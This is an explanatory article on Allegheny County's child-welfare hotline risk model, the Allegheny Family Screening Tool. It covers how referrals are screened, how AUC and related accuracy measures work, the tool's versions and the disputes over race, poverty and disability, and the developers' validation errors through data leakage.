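# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: Its Development, Validation and Accuracy by Race

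## How reports are screened and how a risk score is tested

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that scores reports of suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Hotline staff have used it since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate. The model uses county records, such as earlier reports on the same family, to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care or other out-of-home care within two years. Staff see the estimate as a whole number from 1 to 20, and they do not have to follow it.

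Much of the disagreement about the tool is over how well its scores identify the children who later enter care, and whether they work as well for Black children as for others. The tool's developers answered mainly with one statistic, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and some critics object to using that statistic.

### From the phone call to the decision

Suppose a teacher suspects that a pupil is going hungry at home. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Child Protective Services Law* (1990) requires school employees, health workers, police officers, clergy, foster parents and several other groups to report when they have reasonable cause to suspect abuse. As one of these "mandated reporters", the teacher contacts ChildLine, the state hotline. State staff must then notify the county immediately, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse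 and Neglect* (2021), a federal summary of Pennsylvania's rules. A neighbor with the same worry could instead call the county's own 24-hour line without giving a name.

A report becomes a referral once it reaches the county. A single referral may name several children, their parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adults in the household. The county's options depend on which of two legal routes the referral falls under.

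A child protective services (CPS) referral alleges abuse or severe neglect, and the county must investigate it. State law defines child abuse as an intentional, knowing or reckless act or failure to act, including bodily injury, sexual abuse and "serious physical neglect". Serious physical neglect includes a repeated, prolonged or egregious failure to supervise a child, or a failure to provide food, shelter or medical care, when the failure endangers the child's life or health or does comparable harm. The law exempts injuries that result solely from conditions a parent cannot control, such as low income or bad housing.

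Most referrals take the other route, general protective services (GPS). Allegheny County's *CYF Brochure* (2022), a leaflet for families, describes these as allegations of truancy, a lesser level of neglect or injury, and related issues. Drug use by a parent and homelessness are typical examples. The hungry pupil's case could take either route, depending on how serious the teacher's account is. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of the developers' technical reports and outside evaluations, found that only 17% of reports in the county came under the CPS statutes in 2015.

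For a GPS referral, the county can either screen it in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. (The brochure also tells families that the county investigates every report, which does not match the county's own figures.) Before deciding, staff may do a field screen to check on the child's safety and well-being. Before the county adopted the tool, staff had to do a field screen before screening out any GPS referral involving a child aged six or younger, because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment happen to children that young. The county later changed the rule, and field screens now cover children aged three and younger, children in home or online schooling, families with a fourth referral in two years and no earlier investigation, and any case where staff want to know more. Pennsylvania has also had statewide requirements since October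 2020. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *2022 Pennsylvania Child Protective Services Report* (2023) describes a bulletin that sets response times and screen-out protocols for GPS reports.

A call screener takes the call. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm that evaluated the tool's introduction for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, interviewed screeners in July 2016 about how they worked. Screeners questioned the caller, looked the family up in the child welfare case system, and searched court and jail databases. They could also search the county's data warehouse, which links records from many agencies. Some did so for nearly every report and others for less than half. Collecting the information on a referral took 25 to 35 minutes on average. The screener then passed everything to a supervisor, often with an opinion, and the supervisor made the decision.

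The tool changed that division of labor. Screeners now rate the risk and safety of the children, run the tool and recommend a decision, which the supervisor approves or changes. The software defaults to "screen in" for the highest scores, but a supervisor may override it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in an April 2024 summary of research on such tools that the county's intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day. The caseworker who investigates the family never sees the score.

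### Investigation and placement

In an investigation, a caseworker looks into the family's circumstances and interviews its members and others who may know something. The rules for CPS cases, reprinted in Justia's *Investigation of reports* (2023), require the county to see the child immediately if the child may need emergency custody, and otherwise within 24 hours. The caseworker must judge whether the child is safe at home, establish the nature and cause of any harm, and interview everyone concerned, including the alleged perpetrator, who may have a lawyer present. The county must decide within 60 days whether the evidence supports the report and whether to "accept the family for service", which means opening a case.

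GPS cases have the same 60-day limit. State law uses the term "assessment" for the inquiry in these cases, while the county's reports on the tool use "investigation" once staff have screened the referral in. Many investigations end with no case, or with services the family accepts voluntarily.

A few reports lead to placement, the removal of a child from home into out-of-home care. According to Allegheny County's web page *Report child abuse & neglect*, the child may go to a relative, a foster family, a group home or a residential treatment facility. Under state law, no county worker may take custody of a child without a judge's authorization, and the county must first make reasonable efforts to keep the child at home. A hearing follows within 72 hours of removal. Placement is therefore an official decision, made when caseworkers think a child is unsafe and a court agrees. It is related to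 harm but does not measure it directly.

### Screening before the tool

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services counted 116,436 GPS referral records with a stated screening reason from April 1, 2010 to May 4, 2016, when staff had no risk score. Staff screened in 55,513 of them (48%) and screened out the other 60,923.

The developers also followed each child named in a GPS referral from March 2010 to April 2014 for two years. In that time, 13% of screened-in children and 5% of screened-out children (6% in another passage of the same document) entered placement. Re-referral, a new report about the same child within two years, was more common among screened-out children (53%) than screened-in children (45%). Overall, 9% of children entered placement and 49% had a re-referral.

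Staff were evidently not choosing at random, since the children they screened in were later placed more than twice as often as those they screened out. But the gap is hard to interpret as a measure of their judgment. Many placements begin when an investigation puts a caseworker in the home, so some of the gap may come from the decision to investigate rather than from differences between the families. The developers acknowledged that the records show what happened to children after the county had acted, and that nobody can observe what would have happened had it left them alone. About half of the children were in screened-out referrals, so even with a placement rate of 5% in that group, these figures imply that between a quarter and a third of the later placements came from referrals that staff had closed.

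### Thresholds and errors

Researchers test a risk score on old referrals whose outcomes they already know. They calculate the score each child would have received on the day of the referral, using only the records that existed by then, and compare it with what happened over the next two years. They do this on a validation sample, a set of records they didn't use to build the model. A model can fit quirks in the records used to build it, so testing it on those records would overstate its accuracy.

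An example with seven hypothetical children shows how the measures work. Three of them, with scores of 18, 12 and 7, later entered placement. The other four, with scores of 15, 9, 5 and 3, stayed at home.

A score by itself only ranks children. Acting on it takes a threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as high risk. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, set out the standard definitions. Put the threshold at 10, and the score flags three children, those with 18, 15 and 12. Several measures follow from that:

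- The true positive rate is the share of cases with the outcome that the score flags. Here it is 2 of the 3 placed children, or 67%. Medical researchers call this sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the score flags anyway. Here it is 1 of 4, or 25%. Specificity, another medical term, is the remainder, 75%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome then occurs: 2 of 3, or 67%.
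- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the threshold puts on the correct side. The score is right about two placed children and three of the others, so 5 of 7, or 71%.

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse, and they happen to be equal in this example. The true positive rate is the share of children who entered placement that the score had flagged, while the positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who entered placement.

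The two can differ greatly when the outcome is rare. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Among the seven children it is 3 in 7, or 43%, far higher than any rate seen in the county. In a group of 1,000 children with a base rate of 9%, the county's average for 2010 to 2014, 90 enter placement and 910 do not. With the same error rates as before, the score flags 60 of the 90 and a quarter of the 910, about 228. Only 60 of the 288 flagged children enter placement, so the positive predictive value drops from 67% to 21% even though the error rates are the same.

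Calibration is how closely the predicted rate of an outcome at each score matches the observed rate. Suppose a model's makers state that children who score 14 have a 10% chance of placement. The model is well calibrated at that score if about 10 of every 100 children who receive it enter placement. Calibration by race means that children with the same score enter placement at the same rate in each group. If 10% of Black children with a 14 entered placement and 6% of non-Black children with a 14 did, the same score would indicate a different risk for each group, regardless of the average rate across all children.

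### The ROC curve and AUC

Each threshold gives one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. With a threshold above 18, no child counts as high risk, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by a third each time a placed child is added to the high-risk group and moves right by a quarter each time one of the other children is added. At a threshold of 3, every child counts as high risk and the curve reaches the top right corner.

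AUC is the area under that curve. It is easier to work with as the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered placement has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. The developers also gave this interpretation. Their first report abbreviates the measure as AUR and often prints it as a percentage.

Matching each of the three placed children with each of the four others gives 12 pairs. The placed child who scored 18 outscores all four of the others, the one who scored 12 outscores three (all but the child who scored 15), and the one who scored 7 outscores two. The placed child has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A tied pair usually counts as half.

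The area under the curve has the same value. It consists of four columns, one for each child who stayed at home, and each column is a quarter wide. A column's height is the share of placed children who scored higher than that child, which is one third for the child with a score of 15, two thirds for the child with 9, and 1 for the children with 5 and 3. The heights add up to 3, so the area is a quarter of 3, or 0.75.

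An AUC of 1 means that every placed child has a higher score than every child who stayed at home, so some threshold would separate the two groups without error. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a score with that AUC does not help to tell which of two children is more likely to enter placement. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank children who stayed at home above those who were placed. The calculation compares pairs of children and involves no decisions, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of decisions are correct.

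This is also why AUC stays put when the threshold moves. The table takes the same seven children at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Scores flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0.75 |
| 10 | 18, 15, 12 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0.75 |
| 6 | 18, 15, 12, 9, 7 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.75 |

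A county that set its threshold at 16 would miss two of the three placed children and wouldn't wrongly flag any who stayed at home. With a threshold of 6, it would flag all three placed children, but also half of those who stayed at home.

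## The tool's history since 2014

### Choosing the team and the task

Allegheny County has kept linked records on the people who use its services since 1998. In 2014 its Department of Human Services, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, invited researchers to propose ways of using those records to make better decisions. The department received fifteen proposals, according to its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand led the winning team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California.

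The call for proposals covered human services in general. Over the following months the county and the researchers considered several uses, including scoring children at birth, and settled on the hotline. Erin Dalton, later the department's director, explained the motive in WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021). When the county reviewed cases of serious abuse or neglect, it often found that someone had called earlier and staff had screened the call out.

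The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an older edition of the county's web page, reports an analysis of past referrals in which staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The model had sorted the cases by risk, so these percentages alone don't show that staff were wrong. The later outcomes are better evidence. About half of the highest-scoring children whom staff screened in entered placement within two years, compared with 1% of the lowest-scoring children.

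The work cost $1,185,424. The university received $500,000 of that for the model, and the consulting firm Deloitte received $280,000 for the technology. About a third of the total paid for two outside evaluations, one by Stanford University and one by Hornby Zeller Associates. The county also held six meetings about the project. Three were open community meetings, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

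### The ethical review

Before the launch, Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the design at the county's request. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) concluded that the tool's benefits could outweigh its drawbacks. Their conditions included staff training, tight control over who sees the scores, continued monitoring and enough money for services.

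Much of Dare and Gambrill's case depends on the tool making fewer mistakes than hotline staff do. Any model will wrongly flag some families and miss some children who later come to harm, but staff make both kinds of error too, with or without a model. Dare and Gambrill stated that predictive models make fewer mistakes than people as a general truth, not as something they had tested in Allegheny County.

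Dare and Gambrill also thought it mattered that the county would run the model after a call and not at birth. Families do not consent to this use of their records, but a call gives the county at least some grounds to look into a family's affairs, which a birth does not. The county would also open fewer families' records this way. If staff were already entitled to look up the same information by hand, the tool could count as a better way of doing something already permitted. Dare and Gambrill added that this argument holds only to the extent that a diligent call screener could have found the same facts.

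Dare and Gambrill began their discussion of race with the county's records, in which Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system. A model built on those records could overstate Black children's risk because of past bias. The reviewers compared the problem with predictive policing. If officers stop young Black men more often, they make more arrests in that group, and software trained on those arrests will rate its members as higher risks. They judged the county's tool less vulnerable because a high score leads to an investigation that may find nothing wrong, and because the county intends any intervention to help.

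That distinction seems weaker than they suggested. An investigation is also a step toward placement, which the model predicts. Investigating more families from one group can lead to more placements from that group, and a later model will be trained on those placements.

In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted the reviewers' conclusions and stressed their view that *not* using a tool more accurate than current decisions would raise ethical problems. The department left race out of the model because adding it did not make the score more accurate. It acknowledged that other predictors, such as criminal history, correlate with race, possibly because of institutional bias. Race can therefore still affect a score indirectly, and the department said it should keep monitoring for this.

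Richard Wexler, who runs the advocacy group National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, disputed the review's independence in *Many problems with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a March 2018 letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. He wrote that one of the reviewers was a faculty colleague of one of the tool's designers and had written papers with her. He also accused the county of considering a score for every child at birth after all. Dare and Gambrill's argument about consent would not cover that use.

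### Version 1 and the choice of outcome

Version 1 went live in August 2016. It used logistic regression, a standard method that gives each predictor a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. It produced two scores for each child from more than 100 predictors, both on the 1-to-20 scale. One reflected the chance of placement within two years if staff screened the referral in, and the other reflected the chance of re-referral within two years if they screened it out.

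Staff saw only the highest score for each referral. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool: Methodology, Version 2*, give the example of a referral with two children. The older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, the younger child scores 7 and 11, and the call screener sees a 15. As of April 2017, about 10% of referrals had no score because the county held nothing beyond basic demographic details on anyone involved.

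Dalton told the Associated Press (2017) that the county was really worried about serious harm to children but had no perfect way to predict it. The county defended its choice to predict placement and re-referral by arguing that both were largely outside its control. A judge decides on placement after hearing lawyers for the parents, the children and the county, and re-referrals come from the community.

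The argument is stronger for re-referral than for placement, because placement starts with a caseworker's judgment that a child is unsafe. Vaithianathan and colleagues conceded in 2019 that there were "valid concerns" about this, since a model trained on placements may predict how the system will respond to a family rather than the danger to the child.

Version 1 also had a rule that the county called the "mandatory screen-in", which applied to referrals with a placement score of 18 or higher, whatever their re-referral score. The county set this threshold to catch as many children as possible at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. If a referral scored 20 for re-referral and 12 for placement, staff would have seen a 20, but the rule would not have applied.

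The name was misleading, because staff screened in only 61% of these referrals while Version 1 was in use. The older web page told the public that the county "must" investigate them.

In late 2017, the county's hotline team was short of staff and facing more calls, so it began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded before anyone had run the tool. When the tool was run, sometimes a week or two later, some referrals in the least serious pile had high scores. The county says it was lucky to notice, because it had no monitoring that would have caught the change. It has since added some.

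### What Version 2 changed

In a web summary of its reports, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services dates Version 2 to December 2018. The developers wrote that Version 1 ran through November, and the county's statistics for it end on November 29, so the switch probably came at the turn of the month.

The largest change was the removal of the re-referral model, for which Vaithianathan and colleagues gave several reasons. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation that prompts repeated calls about the same issue. Incoming calls were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts calls tends to overrepresent Black children. When the developers compared the scores with medical records of injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the placement score. Hotline staff also doubted that many of the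 calls with high re-referral scores warranted investigation.

These are good reasons, but the change removed re-referral, the outcome that the county could most easily defend as independent of its own decisions. From Version 2 onward, the score has been based entirely on placement.

The data also changed, mainly because the county's source systems had changed. Version 2 dropped records of public benefits, such as food assistance and cash welfare, because the current records no longer matched those used to build Version 1. It also dropped most of the behavioral health data because the source systems had changed how they defined and grouped diagnoses. Of that data, the model kept only whether each person on the referral had ever received a behavioral health service and how many days had passed since the last one. The developers planned to bring back more of the behavioral health data once they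 had restructured it.

The county added birth records to the model, which it had begun to receive after the developers built Version 1. It also added the type of allegation, which it had at first left out on purpose because it thought the model was best at judging long-term risk, while the call screener could judge the current allegation. Screeners asked for the allegation to be included, and the county agreed because including it raised their confidence in the score.

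The developers also replaced ordinary logistic regression with LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little. It kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables.

### The default rules and Version 3

Version 2 replaced the mandatory screen-in with a "high-risk protocol", which applies when a referral's score is above 17 and at least one child is within the age limit. Vaithianathan and colleagues define that limit as 16 or younger, but it is under 16 on the call screener's display and in the county's own description. A supervisor who overrides the default must give a written reason.

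The developers put 24% of all referrals in this category, although scores of 18 to 20 should cover only about 15% of children's records. One likely reason for the difference is that a referral takes the highest score among its children, so a large family has more chances to reach 18.

A new "low-risk protocol" recommended screening out a referral if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. Only 4% of referrals qualified. For referrals under either protocol, staff see the protocol's name instead of a numeric score.

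The county later widened the low-risk rule to scores of 1 to 12 with every child aged 7 or older. Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave this as the current rule in April 2024, but it is older than that. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, date the change to October 2019. (Two of these three authors built the tool.)

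| Period | Default to screen in | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Placement score of 18 to 20 | None |
| Late 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 to 20, with a child aged 16 or younger (under 16 in some documents) | Score of 1 to 10, with every child 12 or older |
| From October 2019 (still current in April 2024) | Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Score of 1 to 12, with every child 7 or older |

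The defaults had less effect than the county wanted. In 2019 it reported that they had only slightly increased agreement between staff and the model, and said it was considering a stronger approach for the very highest and lowest scores. It said the increase was small partly because many high-scoring children are teenagers with a long history in the system, whose current allegations do not sound like abuse or neglect to the person taking the call.

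Version 3 followed Version 2 within a year. Rittenhouse and colleagues date its introduction to July 2019, and the Version 3 scores in the county's 2024 report also start that month.

The changes to the model are much less clear. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention an update in January 2019, after a change in the available data, but they date the start of Version 3 six months later and list no revision after the January update. The latest version they describe keeps the basic design. It predicts placement alone, leaves out race, and produces scores that correlate strongly with those of Versions 1 and 2.

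The dates matter when comparing studies. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of Stanford's second evaluation, dates "full implementation" from October 27, 2019. That is more than three years after the launch and three months after the start of Version 3, but in the same month as the wider low-risk rule. The evaluators said that the pandemic and the timing of the updates made their work substantially harder.

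### Eubanks and the charge of profiling the poor

The best-known criticism of the tool came in January 2018 from Virginia Eubanks of the University at Albany, whose book *Automating Inequality* has a case study on Allegheny County. Eubanks argued that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The county's data come largely from public services, so a parent who gets drug treatment through a public program leaves a record that the model can use, while a parent who pays a private clinic may not. On this view, the tool treats asking for help as a sign of danger, and families who know this may stop seeking it.

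The county posted a response on January 31, saying the piece had "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) replied on February 16, thanking the department for its openness during a year of reporting but standing by the criticism. In MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports, one Pennsylvania county turns to algorithms for triaging safety* (2019), Eubanks again credited the county with publishing the list of predictors but criticized the process.

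The county's best substantive answer comes from its 2019 question-and-answer document. For 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. The effect depended on who had received the service, its type and intensity, and how recently it had ended. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that any contact with a public program raises the score. It rules out little else, because for the other 55% of families benefits either raised the score or made no difference.

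Version 2 then removed the benefits data. The county and the developers explained this as a data problem, not as a concession to Eubanks. The change removed her clearest example, but the model still used jail, juvenile probation, child welfare and behavioral health records. Critics have continued to make her broader point. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) repeats the concern that a record in a public program may reflect poverty more than risk, so that using it increases scrutiny of poor families.

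### The Associated Press and the Justice Department

In April 2022 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation that raised concerns about racial bias and secrecy. In the version carried by the Pulitzer Center, Dalton defended the tool, arguing that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county disputed several of the investigation's points in May. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work the AP had used, also published a response. On its web page, the county presents that response as a correction of inaccuracies.

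Keeping scores secret was partly a local choice. Allegheny County does not let families or their lawyers see them. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, another copy of the AP story, reports that a manager in Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, called it unethical not to share scores with families.

Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Several people had filed complaints in the fall of 2022. Two unnamed sources told the AP that department lawyers, citing the AP's earlier investigation, had urged them to file. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department.

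The dispute concerned data that the tool had used at various times, including diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and payments from Supplemental Security Income, a federal program for people with disabilities and low incomes. The county replied that these data help to predict placement, and that parents with disabilities may need more support. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that a disability is not a behavior and that parents cannot change it. The ACLU, in an audit to which the human rights data group HRDAG (2023) contributed, also warned that the tool could flag such parents permanently.

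Predictive value does not settle this dispute, because placement records do not show whether a diagnosis predicts placement because it makes caring for a child harder or because caseworkers and courts are quicker to remove children from parents who have one. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (2023), Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, objected that the Americans with Disabilities Act bars governments from using screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein replied that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, on paper or by computer, takes parents' mental health and substance use into account.

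One of the complaints concerned Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose seven-month-old daughter the county took into custody in 2021 after they brought her to a hospital with dehydration. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had explained the case by saying "the machine" had labeled them high-risk. If that account is accurate, someone had broken the county's rule that caseworkers never learn the score. But the remark is secondhand, and it does not show what the score was or whether it affected the removal. The child was still in care when the article appeared about two years later.

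Frank also said that the department opened a formal investigation in February 2023, and an AP story carried by ABC17 News that March described an investigation as under way. No public finding or settlement appears to have followed.

### Status in 2026

In 2022, Oregon dropped the tool it had modeled on Allegheny's, but Allegheny County kept the AFST. As of October 31, 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes it as part of everyday hotline work and reports that the county has advised other places on similar models. The developers' page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists the project as ongoing.

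On its page about the tool, the county gives no version number and loosely describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the documented target since Version 2 has been placement. In 2019 the county said it would explore giving scores to the managers and supervisors who oversee investigations. By April 2024 it had not extended the scores to investigators or caseworkers.

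## How the developers used AUC to measure fit and choose a model

### Building Version 1

The developers built Version 1 from the county's records of past referrals. Their April 2017 methods report, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes data on CPS and GPS referrals from September 2008 to April 2016. They built the model using only the referrals from April 2010 to April 2014, which left time before each referral for a family history and two years after it to see what happened. Each of the 76,964 records covered one child in one referral, so a call about two siblings produced two records, and another call about them a year later produced two more.

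The developers calculated more than 800 candidate variables for each record, describing the child, the other children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adults. Many were close variants of each other. For example, one might record whether a parent had ever been in the county jail, and another how long the parent had spent there. The developers also counted earlier events, such as referrals, over several periods, including the past 90, 180, 365 and 548 days.

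They combined the variables with probit regression, which converts their weighted total, z, into a probability: P = Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A total of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of placement, −1 to about 16% and −2 to about 2%. (The county's later documents call Version 1 a logistic regression. That method uses a slightly different curve and usually ranks cases in nearly the same order.)

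The developers cut the list of variables in two rounds. In the first, they entered the variables in 13 blocks, from the child's demographics to the behavioral health histories of everyone involved, and dropped any with a t-ratio below 1.6. A t-ratio is an estimated weight divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. A low ratio means the weight could easily be due to chance. Researchers more often use a cut-off of about 2. At 1.6, roughly one in nine variables unrelated to the outcome would be kept by chance.

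Next they drew a random 30% of the records, fitted the model again and noted the t-ratios. They did this 50 times and kept the variables with ratios above 2.2. This was stricter than using the same cut-off on all the records, because t-ratios shrink with the sample. A ratio of 2.2 in 30% of the records would be about 4 in all of them. The developers called both cut-offs "rather arbitrary" and said they had tried higher and lower values.

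In the end, 112 variables remained, 71 in the placement model and 59 in the re-referral model, with 18 in both. The developers warned against reading the weights as causes. A strong predictor of placement could be missing from the list simply because another variable carried much the same information.

To test the result, they estimated the weights on a random 70% of the records and calculated AUC on the remaining 30%.

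### AUC as "overall model fit"

| Model | AUC with race variables (95% confidence interval) | AUC without race variables (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Placement, among screened-in children | 0.765 (0.753 to 0.777) | 0.760 (0.748 to 0.772) |
| Re-referral, among screened-out children | 0.731 (0.722 to 0.741) | 0.715 (0.705 to 0.725) |

Leaving out race lowered the AUC for placement by half a percentage point. Part of that difference may be noise, since the two validation samples had different numbers of records (13,201 and 13,031) and so weren't identical. A boosted probit, which fits a series of models that each focus on the errors of the earlier ones, did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.773 for placement when race was included. The county launched the tool with the ordinary probit without race.

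The developers used AUC to measure "overall model fit". In statistics, fit usually means how closely a model's predictions match what happened. AUC measures only part of that, because it depends on the order of the predictions and not their size. If the developers had halved every predicted probability, the AUC would have stayed at 0.760, even though the model would have predicted far too few placements. This limitation matters less for this tool than it might elsewhere, because call screeners saw each prediction as a rank from 1 to 20 and never as a probability.

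The developers also had reason to prefer a measure with no threshold, because the county wanted staff to weigh the score together with what the caller had told them, rather than let a machine make the decision. A statistic that covers the whole range of scores suits that purpose, but it is less suited to the top of the scale, where Version 1 attached a default decision to placement scores of 18 and above.

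Besides AUC, the 2017 report gave two-year placement rates for referrals in four risk classes. The rates were 1.8% in the low class, 4.4% in the medium class, 8.9% in the high class and 22.3% among the "mandatory" screen-ins. These rates are easier to interpret than an AUC, but the developers calculated them from the full set of referrals, including the ones they had used to build the model.

The developers also calculated AUC separately by year. Without race variables, the placement model's AUC ranged from 0.743 for 2010 to 0.786 for 2012. With race variables, the re-referral model's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76 in the earlier years but fell to 0.684 for early 2014. The developers suspected that the fall was due to a change in state law at the end of 2014, which widened the group of people who must report abuse and raised the number of calls during the follow-up period. The county later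 dropped the re-referral model with Version 2.

### Comparisons with a checklist and with simple rules

A county cannot tell from an AUC of 0.76 alone whether the model is better than the alternatives. The best-known alternative was Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of risk assessments that staff fill in by hand. About two thirds of US states use some version of it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Allegheny County had no such tool, so the developers used Dankert and Johnson's 2014 validation of California's version for comparison.

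Dankert and Johnson had not published an AUC, so the developers compared "lift" instead. They defined lift as the placement rate in the highest-risk group divided by the rate in the lowest-risk group. They sorted the Allegheny children into four groups with about the same relative sizes as the California groups.

| Risk group | Approximate share of cases | California SDM: removed within 18 months | Allegheny model: placed within 2 years |
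|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Moderate | 45% | 4% | 6% |
| High | 25% | 9% | 16% |
| Very high | 7% | 13% | 36% |
| Lift | | 9 | 23 |

(The developers calculated lift before rounding, so dividing the percentages in the table gives somewhat lower figures.)

The difference between lifts of 23 and 9 is not decisive, because the two tools scored different children. California agencies removed 5% of children overall, compared with 9% in the Allegheny sample, and the California follow-up was six months shorter. The developers reasonably thought a ratio would be less sensitive to that difference. But they compared the tools on placement, which they had built theirs to predict, whereas the SDM tool's makers had designed it to predict repeated maltreatment.

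Another problem, which the developers did not discuss, is that the Allegheny sample seems to have included children whose referrals staff had screened out, whereas California agencies had investigated every family in their sample. The Allegheny sample had 23,069 records, exactly the sum of the 13,031 screened-in and 10,038 screened-out records in the validation samples without race. Screened-out children enter placement less often, and if many of them had low scores, they would have lowered the placement rate in the lowest group and inflated the lift.

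The developers described the comparison as a "small case study" that gave an optimistic view of what such models could do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services shortened this in its public FAQ to say that the tool had outperformed SDM in the highest risk category.

In a later, fairer comparison, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built a similar model for California, using only child protection records, and compared it with SDM within the same state. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 74.9% of the children in the model's top 7% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that SDM rated as very high risk. This supports the general claim that a statistical model can outperform a manual checklist, but the study tested a different model from Allegheny's, and one of the Allegheny tool's developers led it.

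The 2017 report also tested whether simple rules could do as well as the model, using only Allegheny's own referrals. One rule treated a referral as high risk if anyone named in it had at least two referrals in the past year. That rule picked out 21% of referrals, and 15% of those led to a placement within two years. Among the 21% of referrals with the highest model scores, 27% did. The model also did better than three other rules, by 8 to 17 percentage points. None of the rules was very sophisticated, but this comparison is more relevant to a hotline supervisor in Pittsburgh than California's lift is.

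### Why the first AUCs were too high

While preparing the data, the developers noticed that records overlapped, because a child's re-referral also appeared in the data set as a separate referral. They decided that this mattered for studying causes but was "not important in data mining", since it would not bias the weights. But the overlap made the test of the model unreliable, whether or not it affected the weights.

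Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) gave the explanation in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. Two of the five, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had led the original work. They wrote that they had only recently discovered two mistakes in how they had tested Version 1.

One mistake was that the developers made the 70/30 split by assigning each record at random to the training or test set, without keeping related records together. If a referral names three siblings who all later enter foster care, there is a 63% chance that their records are divided between the two sets. (For two siblings the chance is 42%.) Siblings have the same parents and household history, so their records are nearly identical and their outcomes usually match. A model fitted to some siblings' records can therefore predict the others' outcomes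 more accurately than it could predict those of unrelated children. Statisticians call this data leakage. Records of the same child from different referrals could also be divided between the sets, but Chouldechova and colleagues considered siblings the main cause of the inflated results.

The developers' other mistake was to choose the 71 predictors of placement using all the records, and only then set aside 30% for validation. The validation records had therefore already influenced which variables went into the model. A variable that correlated with placement only by coincidence in these families was more likely to be chosen, and the same coincidence would then make it look useful in the test. The 2017 report had presented the separate validation sample as a protection against overfitting, but it protected only the weights, not the choice of variables.

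To correct both errors, the developers split the data again so that no child or referral appeared in both sets, with 32,086 records for building the model and 14,417 for testing it. They then repeated the variable selection using only the building records. This gave a slightly different list of variables, so they called the resulting model, which had an AUC of 0.74, the "AFST copy".

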